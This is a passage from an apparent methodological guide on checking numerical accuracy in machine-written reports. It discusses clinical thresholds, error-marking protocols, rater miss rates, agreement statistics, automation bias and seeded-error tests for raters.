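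Even a margin based on human variation can miss errors that matter. The same software's ejection fractions for 100 patients were off by 6.63 points on average, within the 5.9–6.9 that Qin and colleagues give for variation between observers. Yet it put 16 patients on the wrong side of 40%, a threshold for diagnosing heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, and 13 on the wrong side of 35%, below which doctors consider implanting a defibrillator.

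### Distance and consequence

Doctors have long used a 40% cutoff to decide which patients with heart failure should get certain treatments, so miscopying 39% as 41% could lead a doctor to withhold a drug. Writing 64% for 58% is an error three times as large, but both values are normal and the patient's treatment would probably be the same. A margin measures only how far off a number is, not how much the error matters.

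How much a difference matters depends on how close the value is to a cutoff. *Methodological discordance between apical four-chamber and biplane Simpson's method* (İşleyen, Tugrul Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of calculating ejection fraction from 1,022 heart scans, one using a single view of the heart and the other using two. The average difference between the methods was only 0.11 points, but the differences for individual scans were often much larger. One method gave a value below 40% and the other did not in 4.7% of all scans, and in 30.9% of the 81 scans with a single-view value between 35% and 45%.

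Rounding can also move an ejection fraction across a diagnostic threshold, just as it can turn 37.6 °C into a fever. İşleyen and colleagues define reduced ejection fraction as below 40%, so rounding 39.6% to 40% takes a patient out of that category. Qin and colleagues define it as 40% or below, so rounding 40.4% to 40% puts a patient into it. A rule that mentions a threshold therefore has to specify which category includes the threshold value.

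Thresholds also change. In August 2026 the European Society of Cardiology removed the category for ejection fractions of 41–49% and redefined reduced ejection fraction as anything below 50% (ESC, 2026). Ejection fractions of 39% and 41% are now in the same category, but writing 51% for 49% changes the category. A new international definition of heart failure, published by the ESC and other societies, moves away from rigid cut-offs altogether. The two-point error is a copying error under all of these guidelines, but whether it has a consequence depends on which one the hospital follows.

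In ReEvalMed, Li and colleagues tested whether automatic scores for X-ray reports could distinguish errors that have consequences from errors that don't. They had a language model rewrite reports with one change each, and clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. In one pair, a 3 cm lung mass becomes 8 cm, which is a significant error because a tumour's size affects its stage and treatment. In another, a breathing tube "within 1 cm" of the point where the windpipe divides becomes "within 0.9 cm", which is insignificant.

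The significant error in these two pairs is also much the larger one, so they don't separate the size of an error from its consequences, but the 39% and 58% examples do. The researchers also describe a rib fracture report to which the rewrite adds a normal heart-size ratio of 0.49. They call this insignificant because it wouldn't affect treatment of the fractures. But if the ratio is not in the source, the system invented a measurement, and anyone evaluating the system would want to know.

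Word-overlap scores are bad at separating significant errors from insignificant ones. On BLEU, which measures how much wording two texts share, reports with significant errors of size or distance averaged 91.6 out of 100, while those with insignificant errors averaged 49.1. Part of this gap arose because the researchers kept more of the surrounding text in the significant pairs. GREEN, a radiology score based on a language model, put the two kinds in the right order, but the averages were close, at 83.9 for significant errors and 90.0 for insignificant ones. The test included only ten pairs of each kind.

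Raters can avoid the problem by recording distance and consequence separately:

| Record → report | Difference | Verdict | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction 40.6% → 41% | 0.4 points | Correct rounding | None |
| Ejection fraction 39% → 41% | 2 points | Error | Could change treatment under a 40% rule |
| Ejection fraction 58% → 64% | 6 points | Error | None expected |
| Lung mass 3 cm → 8 cm | 5 cm | Error | Could change cancer stage and treatment |
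| Tube within 1 cm → within 0.9 cm | 0.1 cm | Error | None expected |

The team can then report that a system made four errors, two of which could affect treatment. If the team recorded only a severity grade, it would have to mark everything again when a guideline changed. If raters left out the harmless errors, nobody would learn that the system sometimes alters numbers when it copies them.

### Clinicians do not always agree on consequences

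Judging an error's consequences takes clinical knowledge, and even clinicians disagree. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert errors into answers to health questions. Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then assessed 117 pairs of original and altered answers. Two reviewers looked at each pair, with the change highlighted, and said whether it could affect the patient's diagnosis or management.

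Reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. With so many yes answers, chance alone would produce agreement on about 68% of pairs, so kappa is only about 0.03. Farrow and colleagues prefer the raw percentage because kappa is unstable when most answers are the same. Still, 69.2% agreement is weak evidence that the reviewers shared a standard.

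Most of the disagreement came from four of the 13 error types:

| Error type | Pairs on which reviewers agreed |
|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 22.2% |
| Unjustified confidence | 33.3% |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 44.4% |
| Unnecessary urgent referral | 44.4% |
| The other nine types together | 84.0% |

These four types usually add to an answer or make it sound more certain without directly contradicting it. In one pair, the altered answer about hair transplants supported a correct statistic with an invented analysis of over 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist said this would not change the patient's management, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent to treatment. Both accepted that the evidence was fabricated and disagreed only about what it would lead the patient to do.

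Every reviewer who assessed a wrong dose or wrong numerical threshold said it could change diagnosis or management. The numbers do not have to be far apart, since one example of a threshold error is confusing blood-pressure targets of 130/80 and 135/85. But there were only nine pairs for each type of error, and a language model had already screened out errors that seemed unlikely to affect care. The result doesn't show that clinicians would agree about every wrong number in a report, or that they would find these errors without the highlighting.

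A yes-or-no question may also force reviewers to pick an answer that doesn't fit. An invented study could make a patient more confident about a treatment without changing what the doctor recommends. A middle option for such cases might reduce disagreement, and would at least show what reviewers disagreed about.

### A model rule

A team could adopt the following rule for clinical reports, and use it in other fields by replacing the examples. Nobody has tested the rule as a whole. It is strict about copying and accepts only 41% for 40.6% among the five values in the first table.

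1. Compare each number with the value in the named source. If the source itself looks wrong, note that separately.
2. Accept correct rounding, but only to the number of digits the team has set for that quantity. For ejection fraction, this is the nearest whole percentage point. Do not accept digits that the source doesn't support.
3. Require an exact match for doses, units, dates and plus or minus signs. Accept correct unit conversions.
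4. Do not allow a margin for copied values. If the system measured the value itself, use a margin that the team has set in advance from the variation between trained observers.
5. Keep a list of treatment thresholds, with the guideline and date for each, and say which side includes the threshold itself. If the source and the report are on different sides, mark an error even if the rounding is correct.
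6. For each error, record both values and the difference in the original units.
7. Ask two clinicians to judge the consequence of each error independently. They choose between "could change diagnosis or treatment", "could change confidence only" and "no effect expected". If they disagree, keep both answers.
8. If the rule does not settle a case, add a decision to the rule and apply it to every text, including those already marked.

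## Choosing between scores, error counts and marked errors

Once raters know what counts as an error, an evaluator has to decide how raters should report them. Raters can score the whole text, count the wrong facts, or highlight each error and label its type. Reiter's *A bad way to measure hallucination* discusses a sentence from a basketball story that is useful for comparing these methods. According to the sentence, the Warriors pulled away from the Nuggets at the end, outscoring them 42–25 over the last 12 minutes. In fact, both teams scored 25 in that period, and the Warriors lost the game.

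| Form of judgement | What a careful rater might record |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 out of 5 |
| Error count | 3 wrong facts |
| Marked errors | "42": wrong number, should be 25 |
| | "outscored": wrong word, the teams tied |
| | "pull away": wrong word, the Warriors lost |

The checking is the same in each case, but only the marks record which claims the rater thought were wrong.

### How a score forgives a near-correct value

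If the story had said 26–25 instead of 42–25, all three claims would still be wrong, since a tie is not a one-point lead and the Warriors still lost. But a rater who scores by general impression would probably score this version higher, because 26 is close to 25.

One way to picture this partial credit is to imagine a rater who takes off marks in proportion to the size of the error. If the source value is $x$ and the report gives $r$, then

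$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{|x - r|}{|x|}$$

with a minimum of zero. Writing 38 for 37 earns 0.97 of the credit, and writing 380 earns none. If a report has 20 values and five of them are wrong by this small amount, its average credit is 0.99. On a scale from 1 to 5 that is 4.97, which the rater would round to 5, although a quarter of the values are wrong. Real raters don't do this sum, and some will be much stricter than others. That is another problem with scores, because nobody can tell from a 4 how much the rater forgave.

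Partial credit makes sense if a system estimates values and the evaluator wants to know how close they are, but calculating the differences directly is better. For copied values, closeness can be misleading. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) gives the example of a player with 9 rebounds. Reporting 10 may be worse than reporting 8, because basketball writers use ten as the threshold for a "double-double" (ten or more in two statistics).

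A high score also doesn't show whether the rater saw the 38 and let it pass or never noticed it. But scores are quick to collect and make systems easy to rank, and raters can use them to judge things that are hard to highlight, such as overall style. Thomson and colleagues suggest that scores and counts are better suited to short texts, because a long text with many different errors is hard to rate for accuracy.

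### Four counts of the same kind of error

Counting facts sounds more objective than scoring a text. The usual counting method for basketball stories dates from 2017, when Wiseman and colleagues introduced RotoWire, a collection of game statistics with human-written stories. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, see the statistics and a few sentences from a story. They count the claims that the statistics support and those that the statistics contradict. Many researchers have since used the method, including Puduppully and Lapata in 2021.

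Two teams repeated Puduppully and Lapata's experiment for a workshop on human evaluation. One of them, Watson and Gkatzia, also gave a random subset of the texts to colleagues and students. Reiter collected the results for extracts of four sentences from human-written stories:

| Study | Raters | Wrong facts per extract |
|---|---|---|
| Puduppully and Lapata (2021), the original | Crowd workers | 0.07 |
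| González Corbelle and colleagues (2023) | Crowd workers | 0.66 |
| Watson and Gkatzia (2023) | Crowd workers | 1.525 |
| Watson and Gkatzia (2023) | Academic colleagues and students | 0.0625 |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. Of all the experiments that the workshop's participants repeated, this one had the worst replicability.

Reiter estimates that the true figure is about 0.5. He starts from the 1.58 errors per story that Thomson and colleagues found when their raters marked errors in 40 human-written stories, and he assumes that a story has about 12 sentences:

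$$1.58 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 0.53$$

Those 40 stories actually had 556 sentences, or about 14 each, which lowers the estimate to 0.45. Either way, the academic raters counted far too few errors and Watson and Gkatzia's crowd workers counted about three times too many. The average of the four results is 0.58, which is close to the estimate, but that doesn't much help an evaluator who runs only one study. The original result and the academic one nearly match, so someone who had seen only those two would have concluded that the method was reliable.

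Reiter suspects several causes. Raters may not know what to count. In the Warriors sentence, a rater who counts only wrong numbers will report one error instead of three. Crowd workers may also be careless, and some errors take effort to find. He thinks marking errors first and then counting the marks is more reliable. He also suspects that some researchers kept asking raters for counts because they care about new algorithms for generating text and have little interest in evaluation.

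Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If crowd workers had just overlooked errors, they should have counted fewer than the academics, but in Watson and Gkatzia's study they counted far more. Part of the reason may be that they counted claims nobody can check as errors. Thomson and colleagues' raters found 3.25 uncheckable claims per human-written story, about twice the number of actual errors. If raters counted all of these as wrong, we would expect about 1.4 per extract, close to the 1.525 in the table. This is a guess that the counts alone cannot confirm, because nobody knows which facts the raters had in mind.

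Reiter helped develop the main alternative to counting, and his estimate of 0.5 depends on it, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the four results contradict one another whatever the true figure is.

### The Thomson and Reiter protocol

Thomson and Reiter designed their protocol as a gold standard, meaning a careful and expensive method that researchers can use to test cheaper ones. Candidates first mark errors in a story that the researchers have already checked, and those who find at least 70% of the known errors can do the main task. Thomson and Reiter recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for crowd work. Early attempts attracted people who spent little time on the task, so they limited it to highly rated workers with US bachelor's degrees. Of the 18 people who attempted the test, ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed. One of the four who passed did not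 take up the work, which left three raters for all the stories.

All three raters then check each story separately. They highlight every statement they think is untrue and label it as a wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, context error, uncheckable claim or something else. They also write a correction and can add an explanation. The correction is especially useful for studying near-correct values, because it records the right number alongside the wrong one. An evaluator can then sort the errors by size, or count how many would disappear under a more lenient tolerance, without having anyone reread the stories.

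Sometimes there is more than one way to correct a sentence. Suppose a story says that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds, when his real figures were 14 and 1. A rater could mark both numbers as errors, or mark only the name if a different player, Solomon Hill, had 30 points and 6 rebounds. Raters should choose the correction with the fewest errors, so they should record one name error here instead of two number errors.

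Finally, the researchers merge the three sets of marks into one list by majority vote. They ignore trivial differences, such as whether a rater highlighted "Boston Celtics" or "the Boston Celtics". If a rater broke a written rule, the researchers correct the marks to follow it. For example, a score of "30–20" counts as two errors if both numbers are wrong, even if a rater marked it as one.

Each rater received $8 per story. With Amazon's 20% fee, three raters cost just under $29 per story, and the researchers spent about 30 minutes more on each one. When Thomson and Reiter marked the stories as a trial, they took 20 to 30 minutes per story. They also tried five raters, which cost more and made little difference to the results.

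The main experiment covered 21 stories, seven from each of three neural systems, with an average length of 289 words. The raters found 418 errors, or about 20 per story. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words, 19 context errors, 6 uncheckable claims and 3 other errors. For the remaining 21, no two raters chose the same type. Agreement about types was good, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.79.

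Each marked error has a type, so the marks also show how systems differ. Thomson and colleagues later extended the collection to 90 stories. The best of the three systems made 4.7 number errors per story and the worst made 10.3, but the best made more context errors than the worst, 1.1 per story against 0.2. A developer could not learn this from a score. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) found that papers on text generation tend to report too few of their systems' errors, and urged researchers to do this kind of analysis.

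### Working out the miss rate

We can also use Thomson and Reiter's results to estimate how many number errors a single rater misses. All three raters marked 142 of the 184 number errors, though for 18 of these one rater chose a different type. In the other 42 cases, one rater marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at cases like these and concluded that most were real errors that the rater had missed.

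Assume that every rater misses a share $m$ of the errors, and that one rater's misses have nothing to do with another's. The chance that all three mark an error is $(1-m)^3$. The chance that exactly two mark it is $3m(1-m)^2$, because any one of the three could be the one who misses it. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{3m(1-m)^2}{(1-m)^3} = \frac{3m}{1-m} = \frac{42}{142}$$

and so $m$ is about 0.09. A single rater misses roughly 9% of the number errors, if the assumptions are right. The same sum for the other common types gives higher rates for words and context:

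| Type of error | Marked by all three | Marked by two | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 142 | 42 | 9% |
| Name | 84 | 21 | 8% |
| Word | 53 | 27 | 15% |
| Context | 10 | 9 | 23% |

The estimate for context errors is based on only 19 cases. Some of the blanks for words and context may also reflect honest disagreement, such as over whether a team had a "strong" half.

The 9% for numbers is probably too low. An error that two raters miss never enters the list. If misses really were independent, this would hardly matter. The formula allows for it, and only about four number errors would be absent from the list. But some errors are harder than others, and raters tend to miss the hard ones together. An invented example with 200 errors, 50 of them hard, shows how far this can throw the estimate off:

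| | Errors | Each rater misses | Marked by all three | Marked by two | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 150 | 5% | 129 | 20 | 1 |
| Hard errors | 50 | 50% | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Total | 200 | 16% | 135 | 39 | 26 |

The totals of 135 and 39 are close to the real 142 and 42, and the formula again gives a miss rate of about 9%. But the true rate in this example is 16%, and half of the hard errors are missing from the list. If near-correct values are among the hard errors, the list will contain too few of them, and readers couldn't tell that from the list.

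Thomson and colleagues later compared the three raters' work with the error list for all 90 stories, after removing entries that failed a second check. The raters found 82%, 87% and 82% of the listed errors, so on average they missed 16%. Any two raters together found at least 96%.

These figures can't simply be used to correct the 9%, because they cover every type of error. Their misses also seem to include errors that a rater did mark, but in a different way. About 10% of the entries on the list match only one rater's marks, even though at least two raters had to find an error in some form for it to be listed. This pushes up the measured miss rate, while comparing raters with a list made from their own marks pushes it down.

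Some evidence suggests that the list is incomplete. In the second check, four people (the three original raters and one new one) looked at the marks again without seeing who had made them. They upheld about 1,880 of one rater's 2,049 marks, but only about 1,480 of the errors on the list match that rater's marks. Some of the other 400 or so upheld marks must be different ways of marking errors that are on the list, and others are probably errors that the other two raters missed. Seeded errors would give an answer key that doesn't depend on the raters.

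### The 2021 shared task

The full protocol costs $30 and takes more than an hour of raters' time per story, so few researchers will use it often. Thomson and Reiter therefore organised a competition, called a shared task, to find cheaper ways of detecting the same errors. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) reports the results. Teams received 60 marked stories to develop their methods, and the organisers tested the methods on another 30 by comparing each entry with the merged list of human marks. Four teams took part. The Laval University team entered both an automatic method and a version that added a human rater.

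| Entry | Errors found | Flags that were correct | Number errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and one person | 84.1% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69.1% | 75.6% | 77.7% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52.3% | 49.4% | 69.6% |
| Laval University, program alone | 50.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% |
| Eurecom | 8.0% | 31.1% | 20.5% |

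Laval's program highlighted possible errors, and one person then marked each story using these highlights as a guide. The person did more than approve the program's suggestions, since two-thirds of its flags were wrong and the final marks were mostly right. The share of errors found also rose from 50% to 84%, so at least a third of all the errors were ones that the person marked correctly after the program had missed them or marked them wrongly. The result is about as good as a single rater's under the full protocol, and Thomson and Reiter say that the work was much quicker. However, only one person marked the 30 stories, and another rater might have relied on the highlights more.

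The best fully automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used a rule-based program to write correct sentences from the game data. A language model then compared each sentence of the story with the most similar correct ones. The method worked fairly well for numbers and names, but found only about half of the wrong words and none of the context errors.

All the automatic entries missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in the test stories. Only 27 of the 84 were simple, such as giving a player somebody else's statistics. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams. One story said that the Nets got off to a quick start by "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Both numbers are correct, so a program that looks up each value finds nothing wrong, but a person can see that the score is a tie. Another 14 were in claims that somebody was the "only other" player to do something,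 which have to be checked against the rest of the team.

Even the human list of errors required some difficult decisions. One story described a player called "Dwyane Dragic", who did not exist, and gave him statistics that fitted nobody. Two raters took this to be Goran Dragić and marked seven errors in the sentence. The third took it to be Lou Williams and marked nine. The organisers kept the version with seven because it had majority support and fewer errors, but a method based on the other reading would have scored lower without being clearly wrong.

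### Marks by crowd workers and language models

Later researchers have used marked errors on other kinds of text, often with less checking than Thomson and Reiter recommend. Kasner and colleagues collected marks on 1,200 texts written by language models, including weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Their crowd workers had passed a qualification test, but for most of the texts only one person did the marking. The researchers then checked 108 of these marks themselves:

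| Verdict on the crowd worker's mark | Marks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Wrong category | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

Only 45% of the crowd workers' marks in Kasner and colleagues' study were entirely correct. When Thomson and colleagues checked their own raters' marks, they upheld between 92% and 98%. The gap is large, but the two tasks were different. Kasner and colleagues also asked for marks on awkward or repetitive phrasing, which is more a matter of taste than a final score is. They checked the human marks by the same method as language models' marks, sampling evenly across categories, so rare and debatable categories probably carried extra weight. Their crowd workers also spent only about two minutes on texts that averaged 118 words, roughly a fifth of the time per word that Thomson and Reiter allowed.

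Kasner and colleagues gave the same instructions to six language models and judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, in a sample that also included a task on propaganda. So the models were about as reliable as the crowd workers. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The models sometimes marked correctly rounded values as misleading. Human raters also disagree about rounded values when they have no tolerance rule. Kasner and colleagues think more detailed guidelines would help. When they removed the detailed guidelines in an earlier test, the marks of both models they tried agreed less with the researchers' own. Even the model marks that the researchers judged correct had only 51% overlap with the crowd workers' marks, and 24% if the category also had to match.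 An evaluator who replaces people with a model may therefore get a similar number of marks but in different places.

Low overlap is common when people mark text, too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares separate rounds of human marking on the same translations. It measures their overlap with F1, which combines the shares of each rater's marks that match the other's. F1 ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical marks, and the highest value between people was 0.51. Language models agreed with people even less on most types of error, especially rare ones. Translation errors are more a matter of opinion than wrong numbers, though, and F1 also falls when two raters highlight slightly different words for the same error.

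People agree more when they judge whether a fact is wrong. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, three people marked errors in 240 texts. Their agreement on incorrect facts was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, but it was much lower on uncheckable and misleading claims. The researchers also used GPT-5.1 to mark errors, and its ranking of the systems was close to the human one, with a correlation above 0.90. This is good evidence for using GPT-5.1 to compare systems, but weaker evidence that it finds each error.

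### Fewer errors to mark

The systems that Thomson and Reiter studied in 2020 made far more errors than current ones. According to *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020), every basketball story they had looked at contained at least seven errors. In the 2026 experiments with GPT-5.1 as judge, GPT-4.1 made an average of 0.37 errors per ice hockey report, 0.76 per weather forecast and 1.05 per phone description. These texts and inputs differ from the basketball stories, and the judge will have missed some errors, but that can hardly explain the difference between 20 errors and about one or fewer.

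Overall scores become less useful when most reports contain no errors and the rest contain one slightly wrong value, because nearly every report will get top marks. An error count is less likely to be wrong when the answer is usually zero or one, but it still doesn't show which value the rater objected to, so nobody can check whether the objection was right. An evaluator who cares about numbers should ask raters to mark and correct each error, use at least two raters if the budget allows, and recheck any errors that only one rater marked. They should ask about omissions separately.

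The estimated miss rates may not apply to newer systems. The raters in the 2020 experiment read stories with an error about every 14 words, and people may search less carefully when most of what they read is correct.

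## Selecting raters and measuring what they miss

To find out whether a hospital's software copies laboratory values correctly, an evaluator could ask doctors, medical students or crowd workers to check its summaries. Whether doctors would find more errors than the others probably depends on the kind of error, and the evaluator can only learn this by testing them.

### What expertise may help with

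A doctor knows that a potassium level of 41 mmol/L is impossible and that 7.5 is an emergency, but a crowd worker may not. Neither can tell whether a patient's potassium was 4.1 or 4.2 without checking the record, because both values are normal. Expertise should therefore help people catch large errors but may not help them catch small ones. This hypothesis still needs to be tested by planting errors of different sizes in reports and giving the same reports to experts and laypeople.

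Experts might even do worse on near-correct values if they trust their sense of what looks normal and look fewer values up. The earlier formula for the miss rate, $(1-\ell)a + \ell m$, shows how this could happen. In the invented example below, both people miss 2% of the near-correct values they look up and 0.5% of the large errors they look up.

| | Layperson | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Values looked up | 90% | 70% |
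| Near-correct values accepted without looking | 95% | 95% |
| Large errors accepted without looking | 60% | 10% |
| **Near-correct values missed overall** | 11% | 30% |
| **Large errors missed overall** | 6% | 3% |

The expert misses half as many large errors as the layperson but more than twice as many errors close to the correct value. Nobody knows whether real experts look up fewer values. They might look up more, since a cardiologist knows why it matters whether an ejection fraction is 39% or 41%. Expertise should also help raters catch errors in wording, because a rater who doesn't know what a HINTS exam is may not realise that "positive" reverses the finding.

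In the Moses illusion, people overlook a wrong but related word. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested people on errors in their own field and found that expertise weakened the illusion. However, those errors contradicted facts the experts already knew. A doctor who has never met a patient doesn't know the patient's potassium level, so this kind of knowledge can't help the doctor notice a wrong value.

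### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists with different amounts of experience resist a wrong suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave every one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists also saw a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

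| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, which also gives the most experienced group's average experience as over 15 years. Even these radiologists gave the wrong category more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

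The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a selection test has to include errors to tell such groups apart.

Dratsch and colleagues tested suggested categories rather than report text. A radiologist has to judge the category from the image, while someone checking a copied ejection fraction can look up the correct number in the record. The results are more relevant to findings that software writes from an image than to numbers it copies. Part of the difference between the last two columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

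*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the AI system and made it wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The readings also had no consequences for patients. The 45.5% is a rough figure because it comes from only 60 ratings, with five very experienced radiologists each seeing 12 wrong suggestions.

Sánchez also describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without its help and 39% with it. Specialists can evidently overlook a finding because the software didn't flag it, so people checking machine-written reports may also miss what the reports omit.

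### What physicians and laypeople notice

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Three language models answered each question, giving 90 answers. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. Physicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5, and laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were.

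| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) | Actionability (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 4.36 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.65 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the models while laypeople rated them all about equally well. This is true of laypeople's trust ratings, where the best and worst models are only 0.15 points apart. But on actionability the gap is 0.71 points, and laypeople ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did.

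Laypeople's trust was a poor guide to accuracy. For Gemini, laypeople tended to place more trust in answers that physicians rated as more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47. For the other two models, the correlation was close to zero.

None of this shows which group catches more errors. The groups answered different questions, the researchers planted no errors, and there was no source record to compare the answers with. The physicians could also flag invented facts but did so in only one of 450 judgements.

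The study does show how little a single rater's score can tell an evaluator. Afolabi and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if differences between scores mostly reflect differences between the answers and near 0 if they mostly reflect noise and differences between raters. For the average score of the whole panel, it was 0.49 for the five physicians and 0.50 for the ten laypeople. If $r_k$ is the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, the reliability of one rater is

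$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}$$

This gives a reliability of about 0.16 for one physician and 0.09 for one layperson, both too low for an evaluator to depend on a single rater for scores like these.

### Thirty raters per sentence

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) used an existing dataset in which each of 120 "highlights" had judgements from 30 people, more than most researchers can afford. The highlights are short promotional summaries that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. Raters said whether each one contained an unsupported claim, a contradiction, both or neither. As an attention check, each rater also judged one highlight containing an obviously made-up claim. After the researchers removed everyone who missed it, only 19 to 22 of the 30 judgements per highlight were left.

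The remaining raters often disagreed, and the researchers scored each highlight by the share of raters who saw an error. This makes sense for a phrase like "a local gem", which is partly a matter of opinion, but less sense for numbers. If 12 of 20 raters flag a wrong distance to the airport, the 60% measures the raters' sensitivity to that error, not how wrong the distance is.

A majority vote can hide errors like this. Suppose each rater has the same chance of noticing a wrong number and the raters work independently:

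| Chance that one rater notices | Majority of 3 flags it | Majority of 21 flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 83% |
| 40% | 35% | 17% |

More raters help only if most of them can see the error. If most people accept a slightly wrong value, a bigger panel is even more likely to vote that it is correct. A number that only one rater flagged is therefore worth rechecking.

Schmidtová and colleagues also paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in 496 highlights. The researchers chose native English speakers with good approval ratings, ran three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. Only 24% passed. In one check, a highlight for a hotel in Dubai mentioned views of the Hudson River, which is in New York.

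Many crowd workers marked too many errors. The company's own experts examined a sample of 60 marks and found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse for long hotel descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, although the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Such raters would do well on a test that measured only sensitivity, so a test should also include plenty of correct statements and measure specificity.

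Attention checks help remove people who aren't reading. But someone who notices an obvious error, such as the Hudson River being in Dubai, may still miss a smaller one, such as 7.3 km to the marina when the description says 7.0 km.

### High agreement with a kappa near zero

Evaluators without an answer key may take agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026) show in *TransXplainRRG* how confusing the agreement figures can be. Their system writes chest X-ray reports, which language models then rearrange or cut down to the abnormal findings. Two radiologists assessed the results.

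| What the radiologists judged | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the patient from the original generated report | 55% | 0.303 |
| Errors in the rearranged report | 92% | 0.468 |
| Errors in the abnormal-findings summary | 79% | 0.095 |
| Safety of the abnormal-findings summary | 100% | Undefined |

The radiologists agreed much more often about errors in the summaries than about risk, but the kappa for summary errors is much lower. The reason is that most summaries had no errors. One radiologist found none in 88 of the 100 summaries by GPT-4-Turbo and none in 87 of the 100 by Llama-3-8B. Agreement by chance is therefore high, and rearranging the formula for kappa gives its value:

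$$p_e = \frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{0.79-0.095}{1-0.095} \approx 0.77$$

So chance alone would produce 77% agreement, and the radiologists reached 79%. An invented example with similar figures, but two grades instead of the radiologists' five, shows what this can mean for individual errors.

| | Second radiologist: error | Second radiologist: no error |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: error | 3 | 10 |
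| First radiologist: no error | 11 | 76 |

The two radiologists agreed on 79 of the 100 summaries, and kappa is about 0.10. Both considered 76 of the summaries correct. At least one radiologist saw an error in the other 24, but both did in only three. With so few errors, a handful of different verdicts could change kappa a lot.

Both radiologists called every summary safe. Observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero. We can't tell from this result whether either radiologist would recognise an unsafe summary.

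A high kappa doesn't show that raters are accurate, since two readers in the mammography experiment could have agreed by following the same wrong suggestions. To measure accuracy, an evaluator needs some statements known to be wrong.

### Testing raters with seeded errors

The simplest way to get such statements is to plant them. Researchers have used planted errors to compare radiologists with language models and to test peer reviewers at scientific journals. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three medical papers. They sent the papers to over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine major errors, a sensitivity of roughly 30%. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic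 publishing*, no reviewer in experiments of this kind found all the errors, and some found none.

Peer reviewers look for flaws in methods and usually have no source data to check the numbers against, so raters of machine-written reports may do much better than 30%. Still, the *BMJ* results are a good reason not to judge raters by their qualifications alone.

An evaluator could select and calibrate raters as follows. Nobody has tested the whole procedure.

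1. Give all raters the same tolerance rule and the same marked examples. Include correctly rounded values and converted units as well as errors.
2. Take reports in which two people have already checked every value, and plant errors of several sizes. Record the original value, the new value and the difference. Leave most values correct.
3. Have each rater check the reports alone. For every value, they record a verdict and how sure they are of it, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain).
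4. Calculate specificity, and calculate sensitivity separately for each size of error.
5. Show raters the errors they missed and their false alarms, with the source value beside each one. Ask whether they looked the value up.
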